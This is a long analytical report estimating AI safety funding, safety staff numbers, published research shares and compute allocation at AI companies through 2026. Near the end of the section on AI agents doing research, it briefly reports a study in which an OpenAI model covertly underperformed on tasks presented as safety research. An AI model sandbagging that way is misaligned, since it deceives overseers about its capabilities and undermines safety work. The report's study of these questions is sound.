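In September 2026 OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company is offering AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States. This could prevent a good deal of harm, but it isn't research on making AI systems safe. If OpenAI counts its own products at their normal price, the commitment will cost the company well under $1 billion.

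### The ratio of safety funding to AI investment

Stanford HAI publishes a consistent series on AI investment. Its broadest measure, global corporate investment, combines private investment in AI companies, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. It rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025. The table compares it with the estimates of safety funding.

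| Year | Safety funding | What it counts | Corporate AI investment | Investment per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, including companies | $19.0 billion | $10,900 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending, including companies | $25.4 billion | $7,800 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending, including companies | $33.8 billion | $5,200 |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Forecast of the same | $53.7 billion | $5,100 |
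| 2019 | $40 million | Mostly Open Philanthropy's grants | $103.3 billion | $2,600 |
| 2022 | $117 million | Grants from four funds | $253.3 billion | $2,200 |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments only | $253.0 billion | $1,500 |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient's commitments only | $581.7 billion | $1,700 |

With the other philanthropic funders included, the 2025 figure is about $1,200. The ratio was therefore very unfavourable to safety at the start of the series and has since improved by a factor of six to nine. The absolute gap, however, widened from $19 billion to more than $580 billion.

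The change from counting spending to counting commitments exaggerates the improvement but is unlikely to account for all of it. Safety spending in 2014 would have had to be $11.5 million, more than six times Farquhar's estimate, for that year's ratio to match the 2025 ratio for Coefficient alone. The last two rows also leave out company spending, which the first four include, and adding it would make the improvement larger.

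Comparisons that use one definition throughout are more reliable, although they cover only short periods. Between 2014 and 2016, Farquhar's total for safety grew faster than corporate investment (3.7-fold against 1.8-fold). Between 2024 and 2025, commitments from Coefficient, a single funder, grew slightly more slowly than corporate investment (2.1-fold against 2.3-fold).

Coefficient will probably more than make this up in 2026. If it commits $1 billion, its total will have grown by a factor of 2.8 in a year. Full-year investment figures for 2026 aren't available yet, but capital spending by the largest technology companies, most of it for data centres, indicates the pace. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October, their plans for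 2026 added up to as much as $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 amount, based on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

Funding for broad safety research may have grown more slowly than corporate investment in AI. No one has tracked that funding, but paper counts give a rough estimate of its growth if the cost per paper stayed the same. ETO's count of safety articles grew 4.15-fold between 2017 and 2022, while corporate investment grew 4.7-fold. From 2022 to 2025, the AI Index's count of conference papers on safety and transparency roughly doubled, while investment grew 2.3-fold. On these figures, broad safety fell behind investment by 10 or 15 percent in each period. The cost per paper could easily have changed by more than that, so this is only weak evidence of a relative decline.

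### How the denominator changes the ratio

Corporate investment is useful for following a trend but is a poor measure of capabilities research. In 2025 it included $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company. It also includes investment in businesses that apply AI to medicine or marketing. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, all of it counted as AI investment, including whatever the company then spent on safety researchers. But the figures leave out most Chinese state funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government funds in China put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

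Other denominators give very different ratios for the same year. This comparison uses $500 million as a round figure for philanthropic safety grants in 2025. If the leading companies employed 5,000 people on capabilities research, those employees would cost $3 billion at $600,000 each, which is McAleese's estimate of what an employee costs OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies also spent about $12.4 billion on computing power for research and development, according to the figures in Stanford HAI's chart.

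| Denominator, 2025 | Amount | Dollars per safety dollar | Safety grants as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 5,000 capabilities researchers (assumed) | $3 billion | 6 | 17% |
| The same plus research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $15.4 billion | 31 | 3.2% |
| US private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | 572 | 0.17% |
| Capital spending of four technology companies | $410 billion | 820 | 0.12% |

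The ratio varies more than a hundredfold, even though the amount of safety funding is the same in every row. The second row comes closest to the proposal by Bengio and colleagues that a third of research budgets go to safety, but their proposal covers company and government spending, while the $500 million comes from philanthropists.

Counting data centres as capabilities spending makes some sense, because many recent advances have come from training bigger models on more chips, and a data centre can contribute to capabilities as much as a research team does. But data centres also run services that have little to do with advanced AI, and the buildings last for many years. Dividing one year's safety grants by one year's construction spending counts all of that spending as the year's capabilities research.

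Switching measures of AI investment partway through can reverse the trend. On Stanford HAI's measure, investment fell from $5,200 for each dollar of safety spending in 2016 to $1,700 in 2025, so safety spending tripled relative to AI investment. AI Impacts, a research group that republished Farquhar's review, put equity deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, or $760 for each dollar of safety spending. Comparing that $760 with Stanford HAI's $1,700 for 2025 would suggest that safety spending fell by more than half relative to AI investment.

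Published ratios need the same care. One that circulated in 2026 puts safety funding at 1 dollar for every 500 dollars that the leading AI companies raised from investors or that it cost to build data centres for advanced AI. The safety funding is McAleese's total, including his estimate for companies, plus the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The people who calculated the ratio subtracted money that the companies had raised specifically for data centres, which avoids counting it twice. They say only that safety funding is less than 1 percent of the money from investors alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 1 to 500 ratio is due to buildings and chips.

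The 1 to 500 ratio may also use an old figure for safety funding. If it uses McAleese's 2023 figures unchanged, it leaves out most of the recent growth, since Coefficient alone committed three times as much in 2025 as all four funds gave in 2022.

The ratio of 2,000 to 1 that Tristan Harris attributed to Stuart Russell is close to the $2,200 of corporate investment per safety dollar in 2022, so it may come from a similar calculation. If so, it compares grants for a narrow kind of research with worldwide corporate investment, including purchases of AI companies, and doesn't measure spending on capabilities research relative to safety research.

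### What companies spend on safety

Outsiders know little about what companies spend on safety, so McAleese estimated it from the size of their safety teams. He guessed that OpenAI and DeepMind each had 5 to 20 people, Anthropic had 10 to 40, and Conjecture, a small London company, had 5 to 15. He multiplied these numbers by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads, which gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, and thought the estimate was probably too low because companies use much more computing power than nonprofits do.

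This cost could now be far larger than the salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $23.1 billion on computing in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's figures. If they used just over 2 percent of that for safety research, they spent as much on it as all the philanthropic funders in the table combined. They quite likely did, particularly if alignment training counts as safety, but neither company has published how much of its computing spending goes to safety research.

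One reason companies don't publish their safety spending is that they don't have to. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when they spent this money, and private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their accounts. A stock market listing would require them to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been public throughout and reports no such figure.

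A company that wanted to publish a figure for its safety spending would also have to decide how to count alignment training and other work that serves both safety and capabilities. A broad definition of safety would invite accusations of safetywashing, while a strict one would make the company look negligent. Competitors could also learn about its research plans from a detailed breakdown. Companies therefore have reasons to withhold the figure even if it isn't embarrassingly small.

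The trend in companies' safety spending is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on computing nearly tripled, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $23.1 billion in 2025. If the share spent on safety stayed constant, their safety spending grew faster than Coefficient's grants. If that share fell by two-thirds, their safety spending shrank by about 7 percent.

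## How many people work on safety

The number of people employed in narrow safety research has risen throughout the boom, from perhaps 30 in 2015 to at least 600 in 2025. It is unclear whether it has risen faster than the number of capabilities researchers, because that depends on a poorly known starting point. The clearest decline is at OpenAI, which closed several safety teams, though some who left continued the same work at other companies.

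### Two counts of the field

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

McAleese listed every organisation he could find and guessed how many people at each worked on safety, using staff pages, LinkedIn and recent publications. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which three have closed and the other 67 have 604 full-time-equivalent staff. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, with 31. Based on a curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025, technical staff grew by 21 percent a year and technical organisations by 24 percent. For non-technical work, both figures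 are about 30 percent.

Most of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations and more generous counting, not from hiring. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the table for 2025. That is nearly three times as many as McAleese found in the whole field in 2022, and only some of the difference is growth. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at about 4 people in 2022 and at 25 in 2025, but a commenter who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 dealt with the governance of very advanced AI.

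The doubling of technical staff is more believable. Organisations founded after 2022 have 243 of the 604 FTE, so the total would have grown considerably even if older organisations had hired nobody. The two technical lists cover different groups, but the differences partly cancel out. The 2025 list includes older organisations that the first list missed, but has no entry for independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations, about 80 of whom were counted in the first list.

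### The early years

The 21 percent growth rate is probably too low, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the year it was founded. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, its first year. For his 2022 count, he had assumed that organisations began with about one person and grew steadily.

McAleese agreed with a commenter that the 2015 figure was too high and suggested that the older assumption might be more realistic, but he didn't publish a corrected series. The table shows how much the assumption matters. Its middle column adds up the present headcounts of the organisations on his 2025 list that were active in each year.

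| Year | Technical FTE on the 2025 list | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | at most 30 (the commenter's recollection) |
| 2016 | 108 | under 50 (McAleese's 2022 model) |
| 2020 | 154 | about 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | under 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | about 300 (McAleese's 2022 count) |
| 2025 | 604 | – |

In the middle column, technical staff grew 3.9-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 31 percent a year. Starting from the contemporary estimate of 50 people in 2020, they grew twelvefold, or 65 percent a year. The second rate is probably too high, because estimates made at the time used narrower definitions and would have missed some researchers. Neither column shows the field shrinking in any year.

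### Who the counts leave out

Several commenters thought that McAleese had missed a large part of the field. One noticed that he kept raising his estimates for past years as he discovered people who had already been working on safety. The commenter reasoned that if the same thing happens again, the true number is 50 to 100 percent higher than the present figure, or between 900 and 1,200. Such an error would affect the estimated size of the field more than its estimated growth rate, which would still be right if McAleese had missed the same fraction of people every year.

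Academics are the largest group the method misses. It counts people at organisations visibly focused on safety, so it omits a professor who works on jailbreaks but calls herself a language-model researcher. One academic commented that many such people do safety work, that many Chinese groups were missing from the list, and that his own centre at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff rather than 10. McAleese accepted the general point and said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

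This omission looks serious in the conference data. In the tracker, 804 narrow safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. If each took six months of one person's time, which is surely too little for papers that usually have several authors, they would add up to about 400 FTE. The number of safety papers in the tracker also grew about 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff doubled. Most of the recent growth must therefore have been among people his list wasn't designed to cover.

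Commenters were also surprised by the low numbers for the large companies. McAleese replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that he could be missing staff who work on safety some of the time.

| Company | McAleese's technical FTE, 2025 | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
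| Anthropic | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | more than 40 (a commenter) |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200, all safety teams (Zico Kolter, 2026) |
| Meta | 5 | – |

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff, so the figures for both are outsiders' guesses. The two figures are too close to show which company employs more safety researchers.

The OpenAI figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports it as part of the coverage of the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kolter included these groups:

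- safety systems, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations
- preparedness, which applies the company's framework for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to follow human values
- model policy, which writes the rules for how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Kolter's figure is 13 times McAleese's, mainly because it covers a broader range of work. Someone who investigates accounts that use ChatGPT for fraud is doing useful safety work but not research on aligning advanced AI. Still, it would be surprising if only 15 of the 200 were doing technical research. If half of them were, McAleese's total for the whole field would rise by 14 percent.

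### Compared with capabilities staff

There is very little data on how fast capabilities staff grew. The best available comparison comes from a commenter on McAleese's post, who used a separate chart to put growth in the capabilities field at "more like 30-40% per year" and concluded that safety was growing more slowly.

If capabilities staff grew 30 to 40 percent a year, their number would have multiplied by 2.2 to 2.7 from 2022 to 2025. The number of technical safety staff doubled according to McAleese's two counts, and multiplied by 1.8 according to his fitted curve. The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would then have fallen by 9 to 35 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence for a relative decline in narrow safety.

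But the result reverses with a different starting point. Over the five years from 2020, the same rates would have multiplied capabilities staff by between 3.7 and 5.4. Safety staff grew 3.9-fold according to McAleese's list, but twelvefold if there were only 50 in 2020. Omitting academics probably hides some growth too. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and a commenter's reading of one chart is weak evidence anyway.

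A better denominator would be hard to build. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* points out that existing measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs that need very different skills.

The same problem affects comparisons with a company's total staff. The best-known comparison is in a March 2026 column by the Bloomberg writer Parmy Olson, who called her figures "a rough estimate". She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred at most. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, criticizes her tally for leaving "safety role" undefined, although alignment research, policy and moderating users are different jobs. It also describes the counting method as undisclosed. The column supports the view that safety staff are a small minority, but it doesn't show whether that minority is growing.

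The share of employees who work on safety can be roughly estimated for OpenAI alone. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post highly critical of the companies. Kolter's figure of 200 people would be 4.4 percent of the 4,500, and McAleese's figure of 15 would be 0.3 percent. To keep the larger share at 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff.

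Safety researchers' share of a company's staff could fall without capabilities research gaining on safety, because many of the new employees will do neither. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs that the leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI and from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic. Research of all kinds made up only 7 percent of openings at OpenAI and 12 percent at Anthropic. If hiring follows the advertisements, safety and capabilities researchers will both become a smaller share of these companies' staff.

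Denain and Hutcheson didn't count safety jobs separately. A newsletter, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, looked for them and found the most at Anthropic, largely for engineers on its Safeguards team. OpenAI's alignment team was not advertising, and the jobs OpenAI listed under safety were mostly in conventional security. Job listings are weak evidence of how many safety researchers either company employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A team that recruits through personal contacts may not advertise at all.

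### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly lost safety researchers and built new teams. The first large group left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. It included Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". By some outside accounts, most of OpenAI's safety team at the time left too. By 2025, McAleese put Anthropic's technical safety staff at more than twice the size of OpenAI's.

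In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team soon had about 20 people, but OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that only about 16 remained. He said that people had given up one by one, and that those focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He was already concerned before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon took him back. Three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats in that dispute, and Kokotajlo thought there was "no turning back after that".

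OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his numbers are approximate because he relied on his own knowledge of who did what. But he had worked there, and public resignations support the general decline he reported. His account is the best evidence of an absolute decline in narrow safety staff at any leading company, though it covers only a short period and no equally careful count exists from before or since.

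OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The safety researcher Steven Adler left soon afterwards and called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). The next team to close was Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI moved its seven members to other parts of the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist".

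The company called this a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*. That is plausible as far as the amount of research goes, since seven people are less than 4 percent of the 200 that Kolter counted, and none of them had to leave. The closure matters more as a sign of the company's priorities, because the team's job was to keep OpenAI's work in line with its stated mission.

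Kolter similarly said that other teams were now doing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research. The Verge Today does not report how much. His 200 people and Kokotajlo's 16 could both be right, because most of the 200 may work on the safety of current products. OpenAI could easily have increased its safety staff overall while reducing the number who study how to control systems smarter than people. It has not published separate numbers for the two kinds of work.

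Safety and capabilities researchers may soon be harder to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice-president, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest in a long line of exits and closed teams. Such a merger might spread safety work among the people who build the models, or they might neglect it to meet product deadlines. In both cases, an outsider counting members of safety teams would record a decline.

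That autumn, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that same autumn that the three dismissed researchers said their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. If they are right, a count of the remaining staff may overstate their effectiveness.

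### What departures can show

Lists of departures exaggerate the loss to the field. They usually leave out new arrivals, and resignations get more news coverage than ordinary hiring. Some of the best-known people on the lists also stayed in safety research. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic and other rivals recruit.

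Some departures have little to do with safety research. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. One was Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who quit OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Another, Mrinank Sharma, led research on safeguards at Anthropic. He wrote that he had constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", but his worries went well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. Sharma's departure, unlike Leike's, took a researcher out of the field, and it shows that OpenAI isn't the only company losing safety researchers.

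When a safety researcher moves to a rival company, the field's headcount stays the same, but safety can still suffer. A safety team is most useful where it can examine models before release and persuade the people in charge to change them. If safety researchers gather at the companies that already listen to them, the most careless companies have fewer people to object.

### When AI agents do the research

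Headcount is becoming a worse measure of research effort because AI agents now do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers, looking for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

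Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, and then starts running 1,000 agents, each of which does as much work as one person. If it gives 20 agents to safety and the rest to capabilities, the ratio of capabilities to safety labour goes from 10 to 1 to about 21 to 1. If it divides the agents equally, the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. A count of people like McAleese's would show no change in either case.

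Agents can't yet do all of a safety researcher's work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose failures that a test could measure, so an agent could try many methods and keep whichever scored best. Nobody can reliably score whether a plan to control a much more capable system would succeed, so people still have to judge such plans. For that work, the number of experienced researchers remains a useful measure, and it may become more important as agents produce more results for them to check.

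Outsiders also cannot assume that an agent works equally well on safety and capabilities research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16 percent of those in matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

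## What AI companies publish and how they allot computing power

Safety makes up a larger share of the leading AI companies' published research than of AI research in general, but the companies keep much of their capabilities research private, so safety looks like a bigger part of their work than it is. Figures on computing power would be more informative. In September 2026 Anthropic released what is apparently the first such figure from a leading company, an estimate that safety had used about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July. OpenAI promised a much larger amount in 2023 but never delivered it, according to people who knew the team involved.

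### The topics companies write about

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and ran a keyword search of preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They included a paper if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This definition is close to narrow safety. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 approaches.

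| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving training on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking (measuring or reducing a model's tendency to gain resources and influence) | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to deep learning that might be safer, for instance with mathematical proofs) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
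| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

Work on human feedback makes up 39 percent of these papers. In the conference tracker, the two closest topics, alignment training and scalable oversight, make up 27 percent of safety papers. Companies have reason to prefer this kind of training, since it also makes a chatbot more helpful. Delaney and colleagues also considered reputation and regulation as incentives, and they did not expect companies to become much more motivated to study model organisms, safety by design or interactions between AI systems. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it might alarm the public, encourage new rules, or create evidence that it knew about a danger. Still, companies sometimes publish embarrassing results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported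 that its own model had underperformed on safety tasks.

The smallest numbers in the table are unreliable. DeepMind had published tests of how well AI agents cooperate, but the search missed them, sometimes because the first author worked elsewhere or the title had none of the keywords. An error in the code also left some relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study. Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers and combined all 31 months, so their results don't show safety's share of company research or whether that share was rising.

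### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and his co-authors, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and his co-authors used a keyword search, followed by a check with a language model, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly to include privacy, bias, policy and general model testing.

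| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety share | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Safety share, with credit for each paper divided among its authors | 16.7% | 12.2% |

Strauss and his co-authors label the second row "All Generative AI", but the four numbers in the first two rows add up to 9,439, so that row must exclude the safety papers. Anyone who took the label literally would get 17.8 percent for companies and 13.0 percent for universities.

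Secrecy alone could explain why safety research makes up a larger share of companies' published papers than of universities'. The shares would have been equal if the companies had published about 780 more papers on other subjects. Those papers would have made up about a quarter of the companies' non-safety output, and the companies may well have withheld that many in five years.

The companies' safety papers increasingly concern alignment and testing models before release. The companies pay less attention to bias than they did, and Strauss and his co-authors say only academics now study it. This could be a real decline in one part of broad safety. But they also say companies have begun to treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release, so some of the work may have moved into the alignment category. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university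 papers mentioned any of a set of risky uses and behaviours, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Those figures are probably too low because they come from short keyword lists.

The companies' papers are unusually influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. OpenAI does even though the data apparently leave out its InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations.

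### Trends at three companies

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tried to measure how safety's share of research changed at each company. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications list, which starts in 2023. The author used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else, counted a title as safety if the probability of safety was above one half, and fitted a curve for each company.

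Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's fall surprised the author most, because people in AI safety generally consider the company the most safety-minded of the three. The drop might mean only that Anthropic's product teams had begun to post more.

Readers found a more serious problem, which was that the analysis didn't cover a separate website where Anthropic publishes many alignment posts that appear nowhere else. One reader listed about 15 of these posts, a large omission given that the analysis had found an average of only 17 Anthropic posts a year. Most of them were from 2025, so leaving them out mainly affected the latest part of the curve and could by itself have produced much of the apparent fall. The author accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

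The three companies' shares are also hard to compare because a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a list of papers. DeepMind publishes a lot of AI research on biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share without showing that it neglects the safety of its language models. The author acknowledged that the units differ and noted that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's curve is based on about six posts a year. The analysis is therefore weak evidence of a rise at OpenAI and weaker evidence of a fall at Anthropic.

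### How secrecy distorts the published share

One reader objected that the important question is how much of the work on the most advanced language models concerns safety, and that the companies publish little of that work. This objection applies to every count of company papers.

Suppose a company carries out 200 research projects a year, 40 of them on safety, and at first publishes half of its safety projects and half of the others. The table shows how safety's share of its published research changes when the company changes its publication policy.

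| | Safety projects | Capabilities projects | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | True safety share | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes half of everything | 40 | 160 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| It publishes half of safety but a tenth of capabilities | 40 | 160 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 56% |
| It keeps that policy and halves its safety work | 20 | 180 | 10 | 18 | 10% | 36% |
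| It publishes a tenth of everything | 40 | 160 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% |

When the company stops publishing most of its capabilities research, safety's share of its published research almost triples, even though its researchers are doing the same work as before. Even if the company also halves its safety work, that share is still well above the original 20 percent. If it instead withholds the same proportion of safety and capabilities research, the share stays the same but the number of safety papers falls by 80 percent, which an outsider could mistake for a collapse in safety research.

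Companies have become more secretive about capabilities. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data in some detail. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how OpenAI trained it, citing competition and safety. Strauss and his co-authors found that published generative AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting by Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

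That fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because output also dropped noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have much less reason to hide their results. Some of the decline probably comes from the data, perhaps because databases are slow to add recent papers.

Companies withhold safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model can help people attack it, so robustness may be less neglected than it appears from its ten papers. Some safety work also makes models more capable, and a company may not want competitors to have it. According to the January 2026 analysis, safety researchers at DeepMind said it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. Still, the companies have stronger commercial reasons to hide capabilities research, so safety's share of published research has probably become more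 inflated since about 2023.

But secrecy can't explain the surge in narrow safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences. The tracker lists 999 safety papers from 2026. For those to be only 1.5 percent of the total, as in 2023, researchers would have had to withhold more than 50,000 other papers that the conferences would have accepted. Companies do too little of the field's research to have withheld that many.

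### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The following May, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. He had spoken to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

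According to these people, the team got far less than 20 percent in OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between revisions, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

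Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings, which matter a good deal for judging a later report. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker article that put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that is a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the readings compare as follows:

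| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | What 1 to 2 percent would be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of four years | 20% | 5 to 10 percent of the amount due |
| 5 percent in each of four years | 5% | 20 to 40 percent of the amount due |
| 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | On schedule |

On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024. But leaving a large share of the computing power until the end is a strange way to treat a problem that the company had described as urgent, and the team was dissolved before that share would have been due. OpenAI could still give the rest to other safety researchers before July 2027. It has apparently never published how much it has given so far.

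Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the beginning. But they agreed on the main point, and their accounts matched what Jan Leike wrote when he resigned, so the team very likely received much less than its members thought they had been promised.

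OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about future ones, but they gave no figure for computing power.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI gave safety a lower priority than it had announced, but it doesn't show that the company's safety research was shrinking before the team closed. OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, and even 1 or 2 percent of it may have been more than its safety researchers had used a few years earlier.

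### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had called for AI companies to slow down so that work on risks could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to those risks, but gave no number.

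According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research used about 12 percent. Safety's share is less than the 9 percent in Gan's model and far below the third that Bengio and colleagues proposed, though their third is a share of budgets, which also include salaries.

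Anthropic warned against reading the 6 percent as a measure of its total safety effort. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training an advanced model. A safety team's share of the staff could therefore be several times its share of the chips. But the Superalignment team's complaints suggest that some safety research needs a lot of computing power, so a low share isn't always the researchers' choice.

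A single week is also a small sample. If safety used 6 of 100 units of research computing and a large training run used 40, safety's share would rise from 6 percent to 10 percent (6 of 60) when the run ended, until other work replaced it. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for an earlier year, so there is no way to tell whether safety's share has been rising or falling.

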